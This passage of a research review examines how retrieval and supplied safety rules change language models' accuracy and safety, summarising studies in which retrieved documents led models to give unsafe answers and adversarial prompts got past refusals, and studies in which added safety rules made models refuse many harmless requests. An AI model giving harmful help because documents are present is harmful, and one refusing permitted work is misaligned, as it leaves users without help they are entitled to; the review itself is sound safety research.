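If a grounding method's effect depends on the model, a developer might hope to measure once how much the model relies on supplied evidence and predict the method's effect from that. Kawada and Kellis have evidence on whether models have such a stable trait. They fitted the same equation to many pairings of a model with a domain, such as word problems or logic puzzles, and then divided the differences between the pairings into three parts. One part is consistent for a model across domains, another is consistent for a domain across models, and the rest is specific to the pairing.

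| Influence on whether a model adopts a proposed answer | Model | Domain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable the model already found it | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Whether it passes a cheap check | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Whether it comes from a tool | 19% | 16% | 64% |
| How often the model solves the problem alone | 9% | 42% | 49% |

Very little of the variation in deference is consistent for a given model across domains, so a developer who measures a model's deference on word problems learns little about its deference on contracts.

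These percentages describe how models weigh evidence, not how accurate they are, and they come from pairing models with domains rather than with grounding methods. They therefore don't show that 49% to 80% of a grounding method's effect depends on the model. The 80% is also hard to interpret because the quick check uses different units in different tests, such as the number of broken conditions in the logic puzzles and the number of satisfied equations in one test on systems of equations. The estimates come from 18 to 50 pairings per row, after Kawada and Kellis left out the least precise ones.

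Prediction works better within a single domain. The reliability threshold, which is how often a source must be right before consulting it helps, depends partly on how a model responds to wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis estimated how the nine models in their arithmetic trials responded to several kinds of wrong answer, leaving out near misses such as 128 for 127. From this they predicted how often each model would adopt a near miss, then used that rate to predict the model's threshold.

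In six of the nine models, the predicted threshold was within about 0.06 of the measured one on average, an error that would rarely change a decision. In Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the average error was between 0.20 and 0.30. For example, the equation predicted that Qwen3-14B would adopt 69% of near misses, but it adopted 35%. Errors in this direction would mostly make a developer too cautious, because they make the model look easier to mislead than it is, and so in need of a better source. But a developer couldn't tell from the prediction alone which models have the large errors. The fits also used tens of thousands of arithmetic trials for most models, so nobody has yet shown that a short test would work as well.

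### Which scores need the model

A developer can measure some of what matters without running the method on the model at all, as this table sets out.

| Quantity | What the developer has to run |
|---|---|
| How often the search finds the answer | The search component |
| How often a source is right | The source |
| How often the source is right where the model is wrong | The source, and the model without evidence |
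| Rescue and corruption rates | The model with the evidence |
| Reliability threshold | The model with right and wrong evidence, perhaps in fewer trials |

Search recall (how often the search finds the answer) and source accuracy depend on the collection and the source, so the scores still apply if a developer replaces the model. Both are still worth improving. A search component that rarely finds the answer won't help any model much, even one that uses evidence well.

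A closed-book run takes few resources and already gives an upper bound on the benefit of grounding. A model that answers 95% of a developer's questions correctly can gain at most five percentage points from any grounding method. If the source is wrong on three of every five questions the model misses, the realistic limit is closer to two points.

But the same model could lose up to 95 points, and neither its closed-book accuracy nor the quality of the source determines how many it will lose. In HealthContradict, for example, models with almost the same closed-book accuracy differed widely when given an incorrect page. For a strong model, these two measures can show that a method has little to offer, but only a run with the evidence in the prompt can show that it is harmless. A safety score from a single model likewise can't show that the method is harmless for other models.

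A reported gain is best read as a result for one pairing of method and model, on one kind of question and one mixture of passages. Gains across several models can still help predict whether a method will work on another. A method that helps ten varied models will probably help an eleventh, just as the human-chosen passages helped all four models that received them. Gains on two models from the same family are much weaker evidence.

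### What a sound comparison requires

To estimate the interaction, researchers have to give every model the same questions with the same passages in the same order. If the method is a search component, they can store each version's results once and reuse them, much as RAG-Stress did when it switched off live search. This setup doesn't measure how well an agent chooses its own searches, which needs a separate test.

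Each model also needs a closed-book run, so that researchers can report rescues, corruptions and refusals separately. If the models differ a lot in what they know, it helps to repeat the comparison on the questions that all of them answered correctly closed-book.

Researchers should run each condition more than once and use the changes between identical runs as a baseline for chance. They shouldn't use the same runs to select questions and to measure the effect on them, because a model that guessed right once will often be wrong the next time, and this would look like corruption. Kawada and Kellis avoided this problem by splitting each model's unaided runs in half. A condition with irrelevant text of the same length, as in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separates the effect of a method's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

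The hardest requirement is an interval on the interaction itself. For two methods and two models, the quantity to estimate is:

(X − Y in Model 1) − (X − Y in Model 2)

In the invented example this is 5 − (−7), or 12 points. Researchers can get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement, keeping all the results for each question together, and recalculating the difference each time. Testing each model's effect for significance separately doesn't show whether the effects differ, because a method may have a significant effect in one model and not in another even though the two effects are nearly the same size.

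For a simple before-and-after comparison, Irankhah and Arif use a formula that needs only the share of questions gained, p, and the share lost, q, out of n questions:

variance of the net gain = n × [p + q − (p − q)²]

Their formula is for search results, but it works equally well for answers. Buskila's medical test had 1,273 questions. Gemma gained 11 right answers overall and MedGemma lost 24, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. With this formula, and treating the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval on that difference runs from −0.9 to +6.4 points, so we can't tell whether the passages affected the two models' accuracy differently. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would take about 4,300 questions, far more than most of the medical comparisons described earlier had. Small studies of this kind can't establish that a method works equally well in two models,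 and they can detect a difference only if it is very large.

Comparing many models and methods also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Zhang, Jiang and Lu made 48 main comparisons in their tests on the three Qwen models. At the usual 5% level, two or three of them would look significant even if no method had any effect. They chose the comparisons in advance and corrected for their number, and the differences in how the models respond to restated facts remain significant after the correction.

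## Do safe documents and supplied safety rules make every model safer?

Many developers add documents or rules to a prompt expecting this to make the system safer, and they can have three aims. One is to prevent factual errors that could injure someone, such as a wrong answer about which chemicals are safe to mix. Another is to prevent harmful answers, which help someone do something the model should refuse to help with, such as committing fraud. The third is to make the model apply a written safety policy correctly.

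The same text can serve one safety aim and work against another. Accurate guidance on toxic gases may prevent a laboratory accident, but it may also help someone who wants to cause one. Since a grounding method can make one model more accurate and another less accurate, it may also make one model safer and another less safe.

### Harmful answers from harmless documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reports the first large test of whether retrieval weakens a model's refusals. Eleven models received 5,592 harmful questions, once with no documents and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

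Two models also judged whether the paragraphs contained harmful answers. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs did. Most of the remaining questions were about malware, because an article on a famous computer virus can help answer a question about how to make one.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

unsafe answers with documents = 0.947 × rate with safe paragraphs + 0.053 × rate with unsafe ones

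| Model | No documents | All paragraphs safe | At least one unsafe | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
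| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without its safety training, also barely changed, because it rarely refused even when it had no documents.

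Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. When given the same paragraphs, Claude gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time and the two Llama models about 9%. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That is roughly true across all the models listed, but a test without documents would not have helped a developer choose among these three.

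Removing every unsafe paragraph from the collection would lower Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then had the same rate as the others. The actual drop may be smaller, because the questions that retrieved unsafe paragraphs were mostly about malware, which was already one of this model's weakest areas.

The kinds of harm changed too. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. The pattern of increases differed between models even though they all received the same paragraphs, so the documents can't be the only cause.

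An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe paragraphs. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, one model turned a passage about why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them into a speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge hardly changed the results.

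Some of the answers counted as unsafe would be welcome in another setting. The categories include unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, and a legal assistant that answers from the statutes may be answering appropriately. But unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B increased in all 16 categories, so legal and financial questions alone can't explain the increase. Another limitation is that the models date from 2023 and 2024.

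Failures found without documents may also disappear when documents are present. An and colleagues found adversarial prompts that got past Llama-3-8B's refusals when it had no documents, but most of those prompts stopped working once documents were supplied. A safety test without retrieval can therefore miss some of a retrieval system's failures and report others that don't occur with retrieval.

### When a refusal comes from poor reading

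Gemma-7B is the exception in the table because its unsafe answers fell slightly when it was given documents. To find out why, An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions, each with paragraphs that contained the answer. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while every other model answered at least 63.6% correctly and refused at most 4.7%. Gemma often replied that the documents had no relevant information even though they did.

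So Gemma probably refused some harmful questions because it couldn't find the answer, not because it recognised the harm. Refusing for that reason is under-use of the evidence, though it looks like caution. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma also refused most of the harmful questions when it had no documents. But a developer who switched to a model that reads better would lose whatever part of Gemma's safety came from poor reading.

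### Which passages weaken a refusal?

In Wikipedia searches like these, a passage's subject, its length and whether it contains the answer all vary together. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these factors in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the passages themselves. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no passages, passages that included the harmful answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, and random passages on harmless subjects such as gardens.

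The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information accurately, in percent.

| Model | No passages | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

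Accurate answers aren't always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on each response. The classifiers agreed only moderately. By majority vote, fewer responses were harmful than accurate, but all five models gave harmful responses most often when the passages included the answer and least often when the passages were random.

When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many harmful answers as without passages, or fewer. Phi gave slightly more, though still very few, and Qwen gave clearly more. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without passages, but the least safe both with these passages and with ones that included the answer.

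In one case, a model refused a request when it was given no passages. With on-topic passages, it responded that the documents didn't contain the requested information, then supplied it from its training. With random passages, it also responded that the information was missing, but didn't supply it.

All five models answered 82% to 92% of a set of harmless questions correctly when the passages contained the answer, so poor reading doesn't explain the differences between them. Prompt length doesn't explain the harm either, because random passages also make the prompt longer.

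### Does the mere presence of documents matter?

In an earlier study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of safety to retrieval itself. They turned five models into agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 95% to 98% without search and 68% to 86% with Wikipedia. Refusals fell most for Qwen2.5-3B, from 96% to 68%, and least for GPT-4o-mini, from 96% to 85%.

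On a set of questions about social bias, Llama-3.2-3B refused 80% on its own and 50% when it could search Wikipedia. A version with its refusal mechanism deliberately disabled still refused 74%, so on these questions the search tool reduced refusals more than disabling the mechanism did.

Yu and colleagues then varied the search for Llama-3.2-3B. A single retrieved document caused most of the loss of safety, and up to four rounds of searching with ten documents each made the model only slightly less safe. A better search, which found 50% of the relevant documents in a separate test instead of 17%, made little difference. They suggest that retrieved text shifts the model's task from deciding whether to help to summarising sources. Instructions to search and then answer may add to this effect by competing with the safety instructions.

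In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, random passages strengthened refusals, which suggests that the presence of documents alone is not enough to weaken them. This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, who never supplied unrelated documents, since even a poor search usually returns something connected with the request. Their agents also had instructions to search and report. Documents may weaken refusals only when they are on topic, or when the prompt tells the model to build an answer from them.

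The results with random passages don't rule out a change of task, however. Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted the refusals by reason and found that more of them cited a lack of information when the model had on-topic passages than when it had none, and more still when the passages were random. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 with no passages called the request inappropriate and unsafe. With passages about gardening, it replied only that the documents didn't cover the subject. That reply was safe because the passages were useless, which is what one would expect if the model had stopped judging the request and started reporting on its sources.

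The evidence so far suggests that relevant documents often weaken refusals, more in some models than in others, even when they don't contain the harmful answer. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even web pages with a cautionary message tended to raise compliance with harmful requests, by amounts that varied widely between models. Giving models the same passages with and without an instruction to answer from them would help separate the possible explanations.

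### Correct guidance, worse answers

Most people who ask about laboratory hazards want to avoid them, so the danger is that a model answers wrongly, not that it agrees to answer. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios about laboratory safety. In one question, GPT-4o had to pick the pair of chemicals that is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. It chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride, whose effects only add up. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents.

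Zhou and colleagues tested whether authoritative guidance would help models answer safely. For each question, they searched documents from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the US workplace safety regulator, and added the two closest excerpts to the prompt. Most models did worse, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A few open models improved on one type of question, but none improved consistently.

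This is surprising, because the questions came from the same kind of authoritative material. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the excerpts were accurate but too general, and distracted the models from the details that mattered. Poor retrieval is just as plausible. A question with four options can involve several facts, and two excerpts may not cover them all. In a related test with a chemistry agent, the search sometimes missed the relevant information. As in the medical studies, we can't tell how much each problem contributed without knowing how many of the excerpts were relevant.

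A second kind of guidance fits the simple rule about weak and strong models quite well. GPT-4o wrote a safety note on each question's topic, averaging about 140 tokens, without seeing the question. Vicuna-13B, an older open model that did little better than guessing on its own, gained 22.8 percentage points from these notes when it reasoned step by step. Proprietary models, which all scored above 70% without the notes, gained almost nothing or got worse. GPT-4o was a special case because notes it had written itself could hardly add to what it knew.

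### Chatbots before and after web search

Developers also hoped that retrieval would reduce errors about news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. Between those dates, the chatbots adopted live web search. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

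| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

False answers nearly doubled, which NewsGuard attributes to a trade-off between answering and declining. But the chatbots also rejected more false claims than before. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. About half of the overall increase therefore came from answering every question, and about half from being wrong more often when they did answer.

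This doesn't measure the effect of web search on any one model, because developers changed the models during the year and the false claims changed too. The monthly figures are also erratic. The rate was 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% a month later.

The rate of false claims also rose for some chatbots but not for others. According to Euronews (2025), Perplexity's rate rose from 0% to 46%, while Mistral's stayed at 37%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% and that Claude's didn't change.

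Whether a chatbot with search is safer also depends on what it is compared with. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists working with NewsGuard found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

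### Policy text and examples for a safety classifier

Supplied rules have a better record than supplied facts. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash missed 87.5% of unsafe images when flagging them without a written policy in the prompt, and 41.3% with the policy. These rates are high because the test used only images that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had misjudged without the policy.

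The researchers then added four labelled example images, chosen from a bank of 50 difficult cases for their similarity to the image being classified. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images each model missed.

| Model | Policy only | Policy and four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 70.4 |

With the policy alone, Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nearly the same share. Adding the examples improved Gemma's result by 21 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the test consists entirely of its own mistakes, which may be especially hard for it to correct.

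The source of the examples also mattered. When an older set of models generated and labelled them, the examples lowered Gemini 3 Flash's misses only from 41.3% to 40.5%. On a separate collection of real advertisements, where staff had refined the policy many times, some sets of examples gave slightly worse results than the policy alone. Liu and colleagues advise safety teams to test each bank of examples on labelled cases with the policy and model they plan to use.

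Along with these gains, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged more safe images, which the published precision figures make hard to see. The published rates imply that it flagged about 11 of the 46 safe images without the policy, 17 with it, and 20 with the policy and examples. Precision, the share of flagged images that were unsafe, still rose from 90.5% without the policy to about 97% with it, and the examples barely changed it. Precision could rise despite the extra false alarms because only 46 of the 918 images were safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash had wrongly flagged all 46, so they were unusually confusing, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary safe images should be much lower.

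### Rules that helped every model tested

A model can also receive safety rules while it answers users directly. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of rules in three sizes of Qwen3: a short safety reminder, a prompt drawn from OpenAI's usage policies, and a guideline the model wrote itself. Each model wrote its guideline from a few harmful and harmless examples, then revised it after seeing its mistakes.

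They used two sets of requests that disguise harmful aims, for instance as fiction or education, along with harmless requests that look similar:

score = (share of harmful requests without an unsafe answer + share of harmless requests not refused) ÷ 2

A model that helped with everything would score 50%, and so would one that refused everything.

| Request set and model | No rules | Short reminder | OpenAI policy | Own guideline |
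|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, 4B | 70.7 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| WildJailbreak, 8B | 72.6 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 96.0 |
| WildJailbreak, 14B | 74.3 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| MaliciousEducator, 4B | 56.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| MaliciousEducator, 8B | 53.3 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| MaliciousEducator, 14B | 48.9 | 77.8 | 87.8 | 94.4 |

Every kind of rule improved every model on both sets, so supplied text doesn't always help some models and harm others. The 8B and 14B models did best with self-written guidelines, while the 4B model did better with OpenAI's policy.

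The 4B model struggled partly because it wrote weaker rules. Its guideline classed clearly fictional requests as safe to answer, so harmful requests presented as stories could get through. The 8B model's guideline required refusing certain harmful requests even in a fictional setting. When the 4B model used the 8B model's guideline on WildJailbreak, its score rose from 77.6% to 92.8%, almost the same as the 14B model's score with its own guideline.

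Larger models benefited more from a given guideline on average, but the guidelines that produced the highest average scores on both sets were written by the 8B model, not the largest one. Self-written guidelines did better than fixed ones partly because the models wrote them after seeing examples of the same kinds of attack used in the test, while OpenAI's policy had to cover everything.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

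Responses to harmless requests suffered little in that experiment, but such requests vary widely. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three Qwen3 sizes on a wider range. It tried a one-sentence reminder, and also a tool that let the model look up any of 107 detailed safety rules when it chose to. The table gives average percentages.

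| Model | Safe answers: no rules | Reminder | Rule lookup | Harmless requests refused: no rules | Reminder | Rule lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7 | 77.9 | 92.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.8 | 88.7 | 97.7 | 5.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 |

The rules again made all three models safer on harmful requests. They also made all three refuse more harmless requests, and the largest model refused the most with rule lookup.

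Most of the added refusals of harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. Qwen3-14B refused 15.6% of them with no rules, 46.9% with the reminder and 80.6% with rule lookup. On the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, all three models refused at most 4% with the reminder. WildJailbreak supplied one of the two test sets in the experiment with self-written guidelines, which probably explains why those guidelines appeared to add so few refusals.

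A model can learn to avoid the trade-off. Wang and colleagues trained each model to decide when to consult the rules and how to apply them. Afterwards, all three models gave safe answers more than 98% of the time and refused only 4% to 6% of harmless requests. But they had to train each model separately, so a developer who adopts a new model can't expect the same balance just from reusing the rule document.

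These two experiments also used the same three models from one family. A safety instruction is less dependable across different families. Yu and colleagues told their Wikipedia agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On the same harmful requests as before, this raised refusals from 68% to 84% for Qwen and from 86% to 97% for Llama, with smaller gains for Gemma and Mistral. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76%. The drop is close to what chance could produce, but GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of the improvement seen in Qwen and Llama.

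### Carrying a safety claim to a new model

Developers often replace their models and would like to keep the safety evidence they already have. The eleven models that An and colleagues tested include three pairs in which one model is a later version of the other, or close to it. The table shows how the percentage of unsafe answers differs between the older and newer model in each pair.

| Older model to newer model | No documents | With documents |
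|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B | 0.3 to 0.3 | 8.8 to 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 to v0.3 | 8.7 to 20.5 | 22.0 to 37.1 |

In the first pair, a claim about the older model would also have fit the newer one well. In the second, a developer could truthfully have claimed that fewer than 5% of the older model's answers with documents were unsafe, but that would have been false after the upgrade. A developer who tested only without documents would have seen the share of unsafe answers rise by 1.3 points, which is easy to accept, but with documents it rose by 5.2 points.

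The newer model was not safer in any of the three pairs. These pairs show that an upgrade can make the rate worse, but three pairs from 2023 and 2024 can't establish a trend, and developers have since had time to train models on retrieval tasks.

Upgrading a model is riskiest when the old model was safe because of a weakness that the new one lacks. Gemma-7B refused some harmful questions because its reading comprehension was poor. Gemma-3-12B, a later and larger model, has good reading comprehension, and in *RAG-Safety-Bench* it gave accurate answers to 74.9% of harmful questions when the passages included the information. The two models' tests are too different to measure the change, but a developer who had relied on Gemma-7B's refusals would have had no reason to expect them from Gemma-3-12B.

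Some evidence carries over from one model to another. The share of a collection that contains harmful material and the accuracy of its safety guidance depend on the collection and the search component, not on the model that reads the documents. The direction of an effect also carries over better than its size. Passages that included the harmful answer raised the harmful answers of all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, so it would be rash to assume that a sixth is immune. Written policies helped every Qwen3 model on disguised harmful requests, so they will probably help the next one, but only testing it will show how much they help and how many harmless requests it starts refusing.

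The number of questions a test needs depends on the claim. If Llama-3-8B answered 300 harmful questions like those in the first table, we would expect about one unsafe answer without documents and about 28 with them, so a small test with documents would expose the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, from 0.3% to 1.0%, a test would need about 2,000 questions in each condition. Even if a new model gives no unsafe answers to 300 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions).

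Testers should give the new model the same stored passages as the old one, along with harmless requests that sound alarming. They should also record the reason for each refusal, because a model that declines because the passages lack the answer may comply once the search improves.

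## Can a system supply evidence only when it will help?

Most retrieval systems supply evidence for every question. An ideal system would decide question by question, and supply the evidence only when it is more likely to correct this model's answer than to spoil it:

(1 − p) × chance of rescue > p × chance of corruption

Here p is the model's chance of answering this question correctly on its own. The reliability threshold is the same rule, stated as how often the source must be right.

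So the system has to estimate the model's chance of being right alone, the quality of the evidence, and the model's response to it.

A system that decides when to supply evidence can easily overlook how the model responds to that evidence. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and a passage has a 60% chance of being right. Given a right passage, both models would answer correctly 95% of the time. Given a wrong one, the first would still answer correctly 50% of the time, and the second only 30%. Overall, the passage raises the first model's chance to 77% and lowers the second's to 69%. A system that used only confidence and passage quality would treat the two models alike.

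### Retrieving only when the model is unsure

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, calculated how much a system could gain by choosing perfectly when to retrieve, compared with the better of always retrieving and never retrieving. The gain equals the share of all questions that retrieval changes from wrong to right or the share it changes from right to wrong, whichever is smaller. Always retrieving is therefore close to ideal when retrieval introduces almost no errors, and never retrieving is close to ideal when it corrects almost none.

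The table shows their results on about 2,000 general-knowledge questions, as percentages of all questions. Each question came with a small set of passages, the "pool", which usually contained the answer. The last column is the accuracy without passages plus the rescued share.

| Model and source | No passages | Five passages | Rescued | Corrupted | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 87.8 |
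| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 77.4 |

The same Wikipedia passages slightly helped the smaller model and clearly hurt the larger one, and both could have improved a lot with a better choice of when to supply the passages.

A real system achieved only part of that. It measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its closed-book answer, and retrieved when this was low. With Wikipedia and an average of at most two passages per question, it beat the best policy that ignores the question by 5.1 points for the 8B model and 1.0 for the 32B model. Confidence is only a rough guide to whether a passage will help. When a wrong answer that the first passage corrected was compared with a right answer that it changed to a wrong one, the model had been less confident in the initially wrong answer 63%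 to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Confidence was little better than chance at predicting which questions needed five passages instead of one.

The check also takes time, because the model has to answer every question closed-book first. For Qwen3-8B, that took 107 milliseconds on average, compared with 132 for finding one Wikipedia passage and answering with it. The system would have to skip retrieval on 81% of questions to be faster than always reading one passage.

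The confidence threshold has to be set using labelled questions for the model and collection in use, and a small sample can lead to a poor choice. Dong and colleagues simulated developers who used 400 labelled questions to choose a policy with low delay and little loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B with Wikipedia, the chosen policy was more than a percentage point less accurate than the best fixed policy in 56% of simulations. A more cautious selection rule reduced this to 10%.

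Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested a similar system on newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5). Each model gave a draft answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the system retrieved passages if the confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold separately for each model, and it was 1.0 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. At that threshold, the system retrieved passages for 95.8% of GPT-5.5's questions on TriviaQA but only 19.0% of Gemini's.

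Across six sets of questions, the system scored 48.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 46.7 for always retrieving and 40.1 for never retrieving. On Natural Questions, it scored 3.4 points higher than always retrieving with GPT-5.5 but 4.6 points lower with Gemini. Gemini lost about half the benefit of retrieval. GPT-5.5's gain can't come mainly from better choices, because the system skipped retrieval on only 1.2% of those questions, which could add at most 1.2 points. The rest may come from random variation between runs or from failed requests, which scored zero. The system also used 28% more tokens than always retrieving, because most questions needed both a draft and a second answer.

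Some systems let the model decide whether to retrieve evidence. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that a model solving mathematics problems was most accurate when it chose not to retrieve. This may be partly because those problems were easier, since the model retrieved more often on hard ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labelled examples to calibrate a confidence threshold for a model that grades other models' answers. A new model would need its own calibration, because the same confidence score may correspond to a different level of accuracy.

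### Selective retrieval for mental-health questions

Retrieval can also be useful when a model is confident. Someone asking about panic attacks, for example, may need practical advice that its draft leaves out. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that looks for such gaps. The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B on counselling conversations and gave it access to 40 documents on coping, mental-health education and safety.

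The model first drafts an answer without documents. It then rates from 1 to 5 how much the answer needs more explanation, coping advice and specific detail. The system retrieves documents if the average rating is at least 3.25, or if the rating for explanation or coping advice is at least 4. It always retrieves documents for questions about suicide, abuse or other immediate dangers.

Experts wrote 120 questions to provoke unsafe replies. The average failure rate was 2.5% (about three failures) without documents, 9.2% (about eleven) with documents every time, and 2.5% (about three) with selective retrieval. Most of the extra failures were on therapy questions, where the rate rose from 10% to 40%. The documents seem to have led the model to give overly directive clinical advice.

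Selective retrieval used documents on only nine of these 120 questions (7.5%). The other 111 answers were the closed-book drafts, so the failure rate was almost certain to be close to the closed-book rate. The result is good evidence that always retrieving harmed this model, but weak evidence that the system picks the right questions, because a system that never retrieved would have done just as well on this test.

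A second test, with 100 real patient questions, gives some idea of how much benefit is lost by retrieving selectively. Always retrieving documents raised the specificity score from 3.92 to 3.97 out of 5, while selective retrieval scored 3.96 and used documents for 9% of questions. These differences are tiny, and language models did the scoring. In a small audit, expert reviewers raised safety concerns about 9 answers without retrieval, 12 when documents were always retrieved and 10 with selective retrieval.

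Oh and colleagues tested only this one model, and it rates its own drafts, so a developer who switched models would have to recheck the cutoffs. Even with this model, lowering the required average rating from 3.25 to 2.25 led the system to retrieve for 43.3% of the adversarial questions and raised the failure rate to 4.2%.

### Checking whether a passage can settle the question

Once a system has retrieved a passage, it can examine that passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the Room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient,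 while one that explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient.

A language model sees only the question and the context, and judges whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Because the model isn't given the right answer, it also counts a passage as sufficient when the answer in the passage is false.

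Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models, such as Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even with sufficient context. Adding documents reduced the large models' abstentions from 84.1% of questions to 52% for Claude, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no context and 66.1% when the context was insufficient, though the questions with insufficient context may also be harder.

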